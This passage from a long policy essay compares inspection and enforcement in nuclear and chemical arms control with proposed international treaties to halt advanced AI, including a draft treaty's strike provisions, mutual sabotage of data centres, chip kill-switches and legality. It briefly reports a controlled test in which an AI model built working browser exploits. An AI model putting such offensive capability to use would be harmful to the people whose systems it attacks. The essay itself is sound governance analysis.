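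The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar division of labour. Its inspectorate in The Hague has only about a hundred inspectors, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari). No member has ever used its right to demand a "challenge" inspection of another at short notice. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The inspectorate's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons.

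### How many arms agreements have inspectors?

Most arms control agreements have weaker checks than these two. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provide. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, and did the work at a two-day research event in April 2026. They distinguished four levels:

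- verified compliance, where an independent body has access and can confirm what states report
- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks
- consultation, where states can raise concerns but nothing binding follows
- no oversight at all

The largest group of agreements, about fifty or nearly 40 per cent, had no oversight. States made seventeen agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

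These figures count agreements, so a minor accord that lapsed long ago gets the same weight as the NPT. They also don't show whether states comply better when they are inspected. Even the top level covers only confirming the facts, so an agreement with excellent inspectors can still have nobody to enforce it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same database to study inspectors in 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties made between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international body supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. International bodies also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The researchers argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

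Inspectors from a rival state have no force behind them either, but their government can respond to cheating by doing the same. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. If they had caught the Soviet Union cheating, the United States could have left the treaty and built the same missiles. An international agency can't respond this way, so it depends on others to act on its report.

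### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq was an NPT member, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material in the 1980s. The inspectors missed a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they visited, because in practice they checked only what Iraq had declared.

After the Gulf War the Security Council gave inspectors much more power. Its ceasefire resolution of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. Iraq had to let the inspectors go anywhere. It could not sell oil freely until the Council was satisfied, and coalition aircraft stayed in the region.

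Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In September another team found papers on bomb design, and guards held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft. American, British and French planes bombed Iraqi air defences, American missiles hit a factory near Baghdad, and Iraq let the flights resume within days.

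UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty, and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and secretly destroyed its remaining chemical stocks that year. So by 1998 the inspectors were mostly looking for weapons that no longer existed. Iraq could not prove this, because it had destroyed the weapons without witnesses and lied about them for years.

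Iraq stopped cooperating in October 1998. On 15 December UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had not kept its promises of full cooperation. The inspectors left the next day. Within hours, while the Council was still discussing Butler's report, the United States and Britain began four nights of bombing. American officials estimated that the strikes set back Iraq's missile programme by at least a year. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years.

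Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, and it was at least partly right. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts and equipment from governments, and from 1996 it intercepted Iraqi radio traffic to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported, citing American officials, that US intelligence had hidden listening devices in the relay system for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras and used them to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM.

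The December bombing made this worse. Many of the targets were the headquarters and barracks of Saddam Hussein's security forces, which inspectors had visited because those forces were hiding weapons records. Nobody has shown publicly how much of the target list came from inspections, but an Iraqi official could reasonably have assumed that much of it did. When the Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, it made the new inspectors UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments.

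Iraq admitted the new inspectors only in November 2002, when American forces were gathering nearby. The inspectors had found no stockpiles of banned weapons when the invasion ended their work in March 2003.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. IAEA inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had probably separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

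The board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April, and the Council asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

The United States drew up plans in 1994 to bomb the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. But a war could have brought heavy artillery fire on Seoul, and the United States made a deal with North Korea instead. North Korea shut down the reactor in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two new power reactors, and IAEA inspectors monitored the shutdown for eight years.

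The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a second, secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. The NPT requires three months' notice to leave, but in January 2003 North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993. The board reported North Korea to the Council again in February. The Council took no substantial action until 2006, and imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb that October. North Korea has tested five more since.

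The inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration more than thirteen years before its first nuclear test. More inspectors would not have helped much after that, because no government wanted to fight a war over the plutonium and China did not want sanctions that might cause North Korea to collapse.

### Iran before the strikes

The board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared work. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes how the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran did not comply.

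In 2015 Iran made a deal with six powers, including the United States. It agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, to enrich it no further than 3.67 per cent, and to give inspectors wider access. In return the UN Security Council suspended its sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution to keep them suspended, and no other member could use its veto to prevent this.

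The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump took the United States out of the deal anyway in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In February 2021 Iran also ended the inspectors' wider access.

On 12 June 2025 the board adopted the resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The main issue was Iran's failure since 2019 to credibly explain man-made uranium particles at sites it had never declared. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States, which had helped to draft the resolution, bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

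Governments made larger claims about Iran than the inspectors did.

| Question | What inspectors found by June 2025 | What governments claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Secret work in the past | An undeclared programme until the early 2000s, with some uranium still unaccounted for | Western officials suspected work on weapons until 2003; Iran said it had declared everything |
| A bomb programme in 2025 | No credible sign of one, but no assurance that the programme was wholly peaceful | Israel's prime minister said Iran could have a bomb within months; US intelligence agencies had judged in March that it was not building one |
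| Uranium near weapons grade | 440.9 kilograms at 60 per cent | Western governments saw no credible civilian use for it; Iran said its purposes were peaceful |

ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) quotes an interview in which the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that this uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one. The inspectors had evidence that Iran had the material for a bomb, but not that it was building one.

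### What force achieved in Iran

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to have been running, but that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. This account is more careful than Trump's statement that the American strikes had "obliterated" the plants.

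Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency cancelled its first visit there in June 2025 because of the attacks and still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*.

Inspectors had left Iran by the end of June 2025, and a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for restarting inspections. By November, Grossi told the board, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the board asked for detailed reports on Iran's uranium stock, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

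In early February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It asked for access, and Iran refused. On 26 February Grossi attended talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva. Two days later the United States and Israel began a second, much longer war, and inspections stopped again. In March a strike damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station.

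In June the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, announced that Iran would let the inspectors back in, as AFP's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026) reports. The same day, Iran's spokesman denied that Iran had made any new commitments, according to Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026).

The board is supposed to report non-compliance to the Security Council. It reported North Korea in 1993 on the day it found the breach, but it waited fifteen months to report its June 2025 finding against Iran. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors of the September referral say that the board had wanted to give Iran time to change course.

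The Council's older sanctions had already returned in September 2025 through the mechanism in the 2015 deal. Russia and China could not block this, but they refused to recognise it. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor the sanctions, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Russia had also used a veto to stop the monitoring of the North Korean sanctions in 2024. A permanent member can evidently weaken sanctions a good deal even when it cannot repeal them.

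By late 2026 inspectors could visit almost no sites in Iran. Murphy reports that between September and November they inspected only Bushehr. In November the agency said that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand to inspect bombed sites while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks on them (quoted in Rahman (2026), *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*).

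### Is inspection without force empty?

Critics of the IAEA have long argued, as Baruch's team did in 1946, that a warning is not enough. North Korea is their best example. Iraq also supports their case, since inspectors there got the most access when the government feared an attack, and returned in 2002 only because an army was gathering.

But inspectors have also had good access without an army nearby. They watched the North Korean reactor for eight years and Iran's much larger programme for several, because both governments were getting something in return. These bargains were fragile, and each broke down after an American president who disliked it took office, although North Korea's secret enrichment was a serious breach in itself. Threats have the same weakness, because a later government can drop them too.

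An inspector's report can also be useful without military action. The sanctions that helped bring Iran to the negotiating table before 2015 depended on the findings of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2003 the inspectors in Iraq were closer to the truth about its weapons than the American and British governments, which went to war anyway.

### Does force destroy inspection?

The opposite criticism is that states which bomb a nuclear programme lose track of it. The Iranian figures strongly support this. By 12 June 2025 inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or 98 per cent of it. They have verified none of it since. In September 2025 the agency was already warning, in a report also called *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that its monthly check was overdue.

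The same report quotes a letter, sent on the first day of the attacks, in which Iran's foreign minister promised "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any move. But a government under attack has good reason to move its uranium without telling anyone, including an agency with the United States on its board.

Bombing can also damage trust in the inspectors. In May 2025 two inspectors took some pages describing the inside of Iran's underground plant at Fordow back to Vienna, apparently by mistake. The agency returned them within two weeks and said they contained nothing that put the site at risk. The United States bombed Fordow in June, and Iran barred the two inspectors in August. There is no public evidence that the pages helped anyone choose targets, but after what happened in Iraq the agency could not expect Iran to believe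 this assurance.

The American and Israeli attacks explain much of the access inspectors have lost in Iran since June 2025. They don't explain the IAEA board's original finding of non-compliance, which came a day before the first attack and concerned Iran's conduct since 2019. Iran therefore goes too far in blaming the attacks for what the West calls non-compliance, as its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, does in remarks reported in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

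Force can also do things that inspectors can't. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor, and Syria is not known to have built another. But that programme depended on a single building that inspectors had never seen, so the attack could not disrupt inspections of it. Inspectors had been visiting Iraq's Osirak reactor before Israel bombed it in 1981. "Revisiting Osirak" (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the attack turned a hesitant Iraqi effort into a determined and secret one.

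The two criticisms conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about threatening force and the other about using it. The threat of force helped inspectors in Iraq, while large attacks ended inspection there in 1998 and in Iran in 2025. The small strikes on Iraq in January 1993 did not end inspection, probably because Iraq could stop them by letting UNSCOM's aircraft fly. Iran had no similar way to stop Israel's attacks in June 2025, because Israel was trying to destroy the nuclear programme, not to get inspectors into it. A threat has to be believable, so a government that relies on one may eventually have to carry it out and lose the access it was trying to protect.

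Nobody outside Iran can now count its uranium, and whether the strikes made a bomb less likely depends largely on where that uranium is. If inspectors eventually find all 440.9 kilograms, the strikes will look much better than they do today. If 42 kilograms are missing, Iran might have enough for a bomb, and the agency may never establish when the missing uranium disappeared.

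## Who would use force under the proposed AI agreements?

The most detailed proposal for an international halt to advanced AI is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute first published in November 2025. It would let any member attack a forbidden AI project with its own forces and on its own judgment, with a review afterwards. Something similar happened in Iran, where the inspectors had no say over what followed their reports, and the governments that bombed the nuclear sites did not wait for the Security Council to decide.

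### What the draft would set up

The agreement's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy, pay the regular budget and appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track AI chips and check how people use them. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could invite other states to some of its discussions.

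The Council could also amend the whole agreement without the consent of the other members, who could only send it recommendations. For most states, the Council would therefore be a supranational body much like the Security Council, with two vetoes instead of five.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat fewer than developers used to train several leading models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

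Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a hidden cluster of 1,600, costing perhaps $50 million, could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about the same time.

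Article II presumes that any unauthorised training run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. The American consultants of 1946 also wanted to avoid having to prove intent when they proposed that only an international authority should mine uranium.

A member that suspects a hidden project can request a challenge inspection under Article X. The Council must approve each one by consensus. The host must then give access within 24 hours, but it can reject individual inspectors and need not accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

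Under Article XI, a member accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

Article XII lets a member with "credible evidence" of a banned project take "Protective Actions" without waiting for that finding. These can include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

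A state can leave the draft agreement on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Members can still attack it later if it starts a banned project, and they can also attack states that never joined. These terms are meant to keep a state from doing with AI what North Korea did when it left the NPT and built a bomb. But the ability to leave seems to have been the best protection that members of earlier leagues had against their strongest member, and the draft deliberately removes most of that protection.

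### The same data centre in two countries

Suppose a defector from a small country that never signed the agreement tells American officials about an undeclared data centre there. It holds 1,600 chips, and a banned training run began yesterday.

Article X encourages members to look for such projects in non-member states. The United States and China could agree to ask for an inspection, but the country, as a non-member, would have no treaty duty to allow one. The complaints procedure covers only disputes between members. Even if it applied, allowing five days for an explanation and one more for access would take up nearly all of the week-long run. A government that believed the defector could call the situation an emergency and attack the same day.

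That government could be any member, including a neighbour with an old territorial claim, and it would not need anyone else to agree that the evidence was credible. If the United States attacked, it could block a finding that the attack was unjustified. If the neighbour attacked, the Council could act against it only if the United States and China both agreed. The country under attack could not file a complaint, because only members can.

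The attack must stop once the coalition certifies that the project has ended or someone verifies that the chips are gone. But the United States could apparently veto the certificate, much as the "reverse veto" kept the 1990 authorisation against Iraq in force.

Now suppose the data centre is in Nevada and the defector goes to China. China asks for a challenge inspection and then asks the Council to find a violation, and the United States votes no both times.

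On paper, China could still bomb Nevada under Article XII. The United States would have promised not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression, and China could use the consensus rule to block any finding that the attack was unjustified, just as the United States could block a finding that it had broken the limits. In practice, the United States would deny the evidence, and an open attack on its territory could start a nuclear war, so China would more likely try covert sabotage or restart its own programme.

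| | Small non-member | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the evidence | Members' intelligence agencies | Mostly Chinese intelligence |
| Who can block an inspection | The country itself, the United States or China | The United States or China |
| Who can block a finding of violation | No formal procedure for non-members | The United States or China |
| Who may strike | Any member | Any member, but few would dare |
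| Who reviews the strike | The United States and China, by consensus | The United States and China, by consensus |

Madison's objection to Paterson's plan in 1787 applies here almost unchanged, since the members could use force against a weak state much more easily than against either of the two strongest states. Scher and colleagues explain that decision-making power in the draft "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities", and they doubt that either power would join on other terms. They hope the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling before they strike, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

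Another version, *Article XII*, appears on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It also requires the Council to report each review to a conference of all the parties. Smaller members would at least hear the case, though the article gives them no power to overturn the result.

### A coalition of rivals

In its essay on coalitions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares cooperation between the United States and China on the agreement to a wartime alliance between enemies. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. The institute thinks superintelligence is at least as serious a threat as the Nazis were, and that governments that understood the threat would therefore put their quarrels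 aside too.

The essay contrasts such coalitions with NATO, which exists to deter attacks. It predicts that some governments or companies will find superintelligence too tempting for threats to work, so the others will have to defeat their projects. It allows for disagreement about the danger. In the scenario it presents as plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

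The institute also distinguishes its plan from nonproliferation. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and is meant to stop others from getting them. The institute's plan would ban everyone from building superintelligence, including the states that enforce the ban, which makes it fairer than the NPT on this point.

The institute anticipates the objection that the threat from AI is not clear, external or defeatable, and answers that it will become clearer with time. The objection that the threat is not external is harder to answer, because a wartime coalition fights an enemy outside its membership, while a banned AI project could be inside a member's own data centre. The plan is therefore closer to collective security, where the offender may be a member with a vote on enforcement.

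Two of the alliances the institute cites as examples also broke up while the threat remained. Venice and Spain beat the Ottoman fleet at Lepanto in 1571, but Venice made a separate peace in 1573 to protect its trade, and the Ottomans took Tunis from Spain the next year. China's Nationalists and Communists were fighting each other again by January 1941, when Japan still occupied much of the country. A member of an AI coalition might be just as tempted to leave early, because it could use its chips for profit.

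Scher and colleagues respond to the danger of abuse by arguing that states already attack weapons programmes that frighten them, as they did in Iraq and Iran, and that an explicit article can at least set limits on such attacks and show governments what would provoke one. They also compare the agreement's risks with those of doing nothing. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power, with very little public oversight.

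The comparison is reasonable for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it gives a small country no reason to let the United States and China judge their own air strikes. A wider group of members could review each attack afterward, which wouldn't delay it. Scher and colleagues allow for adding members to the Council, but each new member would also get a veto, making it even harder to find that an attack was unjustified.

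### Sabotage without an agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that mutual threats could provide much of this enforcement without any institution. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises their forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, so they will attack its data centres by hacking them or even striking their computers and power supply. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

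The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, because deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everyone can see. A saboteur has to notice a project early enough to stop it, and know how close it is to finishing.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and a Chinese attack sets the American project back by a year. China now leads by six months, so the United States has the same reason to attack that China had. The two might reach a stalemate in which neither gets far. They might also keep escalating, or one of them might hide a project well enough to finish it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that threats of sabotage would produce stability.

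Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, have called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that they mistake self-defence for aggression, and that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. It adds that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when much less is at stake.

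So the threat probably exists whether or not any government announces it. But the same data centre might produce a better commercial chatbot or an early step towards military dominance, and each government would have to decide for itself which of the two it was seeing.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the United States as a possible target. Rivals who believed that AI would give it the power to dominate others might take extreme action to prevent this, even if the belief were false. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make itself safer by demonstrating restraint in how it would use powerful AI. This requires much less cooperation than a treaty, but a rival would still need some way to tell real restraint from a promise.

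Article XII is much like mutual sabotage, since each state decides for itself when to attack. The draft's main addition is an agreed limit. A government knows it is complying if its training runs stay below 10²² operations or have the inspectors' approval, whereas under mutual sabotage it has to guess what its rivals will tolerate.

### Could shared fear replace enforcement?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to comply as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other is racing. If both governments saw the race this way, an agreement between them wouldn't need much enforcement.

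The table gives a state's own score for each outcome, with invented numbers.

| This state's choice | The other state halts | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if it thinks winning alone is a prize | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if it thinks winning alone is dangerous | 2 | 1 |

A government that sees winning as a prize should race whether or not the other halts. One that expects a lone winner to start a war or lose control of its AI should halt if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will halt. If it is less worried and scores a lone win at 2.8, it needs to be about 83 per cent sure. Inspectors could therefore help a lot here even without force behind them, because they make each side more confident that the other will halt.

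*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, similarly argues that fear would make a government that understood the threat want to join a ban and help enforce it. It says that people who expect countries to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and only a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. But it accepts that some leaders might think this way, and concludes that military force "may be required" against them.

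Shared fear would have to reach every government that could build the technology and survive changes of leadership. Even sincere fear might not be enough, because a leader who thinks superintelligence would be fatal might still think that going slightly over the training limit is safe and profitable. States would then face the prisoner's dilemma again over small violations, and several could move gradually towards the danger together while each believed it was being careful.

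### Inspectors and chip controls

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an arrangement that uses no military force. An international organisation would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or buy products that relied on those countries' AI.

A trade ban might put real pressure on most states, because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Scher and colleagues also start with export controls and sanctions and treat force as a last resort. But a ban can't remove chips that a country already has. It would also do little to stop China, which designs and makes its own AI chips, unless China wanted to take part.

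Better algorithms would also weaken chip controls. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²². Anyone with sixteen chips could then train it in a week without permission. The researchers' draft therefore also bans research that makes AI more capable or more efficient to train, which is a much more intrusive rule than a chip ban.

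An agency without force would also have trouble with a country that openly broke the rules. If a government expelled the inspectors and took over a declared data centre, it could finish a short training run before sanctions had much effect.

Scher and colleagues mention ways to stop a project without bombing it, but left them out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. They could require new chips to stop working without regular approval from several countries, or put important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them.

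A working switch would let China respond to the data centre in Nevada without attacking the United States, so it seems more promising against a great power than anything in Article XII. But either side might be tempted to use it in a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan, and hackers might gain control of it. Engineers would also have to make it very hard for a government to remove the switch from chips on its own soil.

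### Is a pre-emptive strike on AI legal?

Article XII claims a legal basis in Article 51 of the UN Charter. According to *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, an article in the Houston Law Review, governments may use force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* concludes that the American attack on Iran in 2026 met neither condition, and that its illegality "is not in dispute".

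Lawyers agree less than that conclusion implies. The Federalist Society, an American association of mostly conservative lawyers, asked at its *2026 Mike Lewis Memorial Forum* (2026) whether the traditional limits on anticipatory self-defence adequately account for modern threats.

The argument is old. Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine* describes a dispute over how Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, had defined an "imminent" attack. Jack Goldsmith thought the definition was virtually the same as President George W. Bush's doctrine of pre-emption, while the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem saw a big difference.

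On a broad reading of imminence, a state can act during its last chance to stop an attack, even if the attack is some way off. A government could claim that a training run was its last chance, because nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed. But self-defence still requires someone to be planning an attack. If the fear is that a rival would use superintelligence to conquer others, a lawyer could argue that this requirement is met. Scher and colleagues, however, mainly fear that a developer will lose control of its AI by accident, and an accident is not normally an armed attack.

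Nuclear precedents don't help much either. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, even though a reactor is more obviously connected to a weapon than a data centre is.

The draft's legal case for using force is stronger when the target is a member. A state can consent to foreign force on its territory, and members of the African Union have accepted in advance that the Union may intervene to stop genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts if the government objects at the time. But a treaty can't normally bind a state that never accepted it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, UN members' duties under the Charter override their other agreements. The legal case is therefore weakest against non-members, which members would probably find easiest to attack.

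The Security Council could solve this problem by authorising an attack. It has wide discretion over what counts as a threat to the peace, and in 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which had no aggressor. If the United States and China already agreed on a ban, they would need to persuade Britain, France and Russia not to use their vetoes. Authorisation could provide a sound legal basis for force against a small state, but never against one of the five permanent members, because that member could veto it.

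A government that expected to be destroyed if it waited would probably attack even if the attack was illegal. Legality would still affect how much help it got, because governments that thought the attack unlawful might refuse to let it use their bases, as some NATO allies did during the war with Iran, or leave the coalition.

### How close are governments to any of this?

Scher and colleagues expect states to build up to the proposed agreement in stages. The first stage includes a joint American and Chinese declaration on responsible AI, with a promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Later the two countries would notify each other of large training runs and test ways to verify how chips are used, before setting binding limits.

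The United States and China have barely begun the first stage. In 2024 they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that each side already wanted this policy for its own reasons, so they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Brookings thinks later understandings might follow the same model. That could work for rules that neither side wants to break, but not for a ban on building better AI, which at least one side would want to break.

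In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. China had been more welcoming that July, when it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. But China presented it mainly as a way to share AI's benefits and coordinate rules, a much smaller commitment than letting American inspectors approve Chinese training runs.

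In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy suggested that a new dialogue between the two countries in 2026 could begin with sharing information about risks, and expected no agreement at first. Brookings listed questions that the two sides still had to settle, including who should take part, how to treat models that anyone can download, and whether to discuss American export controls on chips. Under the draft agreement, officials from the same two governments would have to work together in each other's data centres.

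Pressure for an agreement has also come from outside the two leading powers. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. As of early December 2026, they had not done so. In September 2026, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' own warnings required urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

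On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks could eventually grow into inspections, but the compact's announced aims do not include a cap on training or the use of force against violators.

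## How could an AI control body become a military power?

Under the draft agreement to halt advanced AI, members would attack forbidden projects with their own forces, while a technical body tracked chips and inspected data centres. Such a body would start without an army, but it could still come to coerce states, either with forces its members gave it after failing to act themselves or through its control over chips. An international body that built advanced AI instead of banning it might gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Automated weapons would make any of these bodies harder to restrain, because governments could no longer do so by withholding troops.

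### An inspectorate that acquires forces

An inspectorate could gain forces gradually, without anyone having planned it:

1. Inspectors report a banned training run.
2. No member acts, because each would rather leave the cost to someone else or because a powerful state protects the offender.
3. After a few such failures, members let the inspectorate act for itself, perhaps starting with armed guards at data centres and a team that can disable chips.
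4. The new force needs intelligence, transport and bases, so members provide those too.
5. The force becomes too strong for most members to resist.

The least likely step is that members would agree to arm the inspectorate. A government that won't enforce a rule itself has little reason to pay for a force that might later enforce the rule against it. The UN's permanent members never supplied the troops they had promised the Security Council. The IAEA still has no force of its own after almost seventy years, even though its warnings about North Korea achieved little.

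Hacking could be an exception, because it needs no troops. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable AI model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A guarded data centre is a much harder target than an out-of-date browser. But a control body would already employ AI experts and know the layout of the sites it inspected, so it might be able to build a hacking unit from its ordinary budget. Members that wanted to avoid a confrontation might welcome this.

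Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their draft, such as the centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers. They think tracking would be fairly easy because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban. To limit abuse, they suggest dividing control among several governments, defining each power narrowly and being open about its use.

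### Switching off chips

If engineers can build AI chips that stop working without regular permission, whoever gives the permission could coerce a country without any soldiers:

1. Governments agree that AI chips will run only with a permit that the control body renews every month.
2. Banks, hospitals and armies come to depend on AI that uses those chips.
3. The body, or the governments that control it, threatens to withhold one country's permits.
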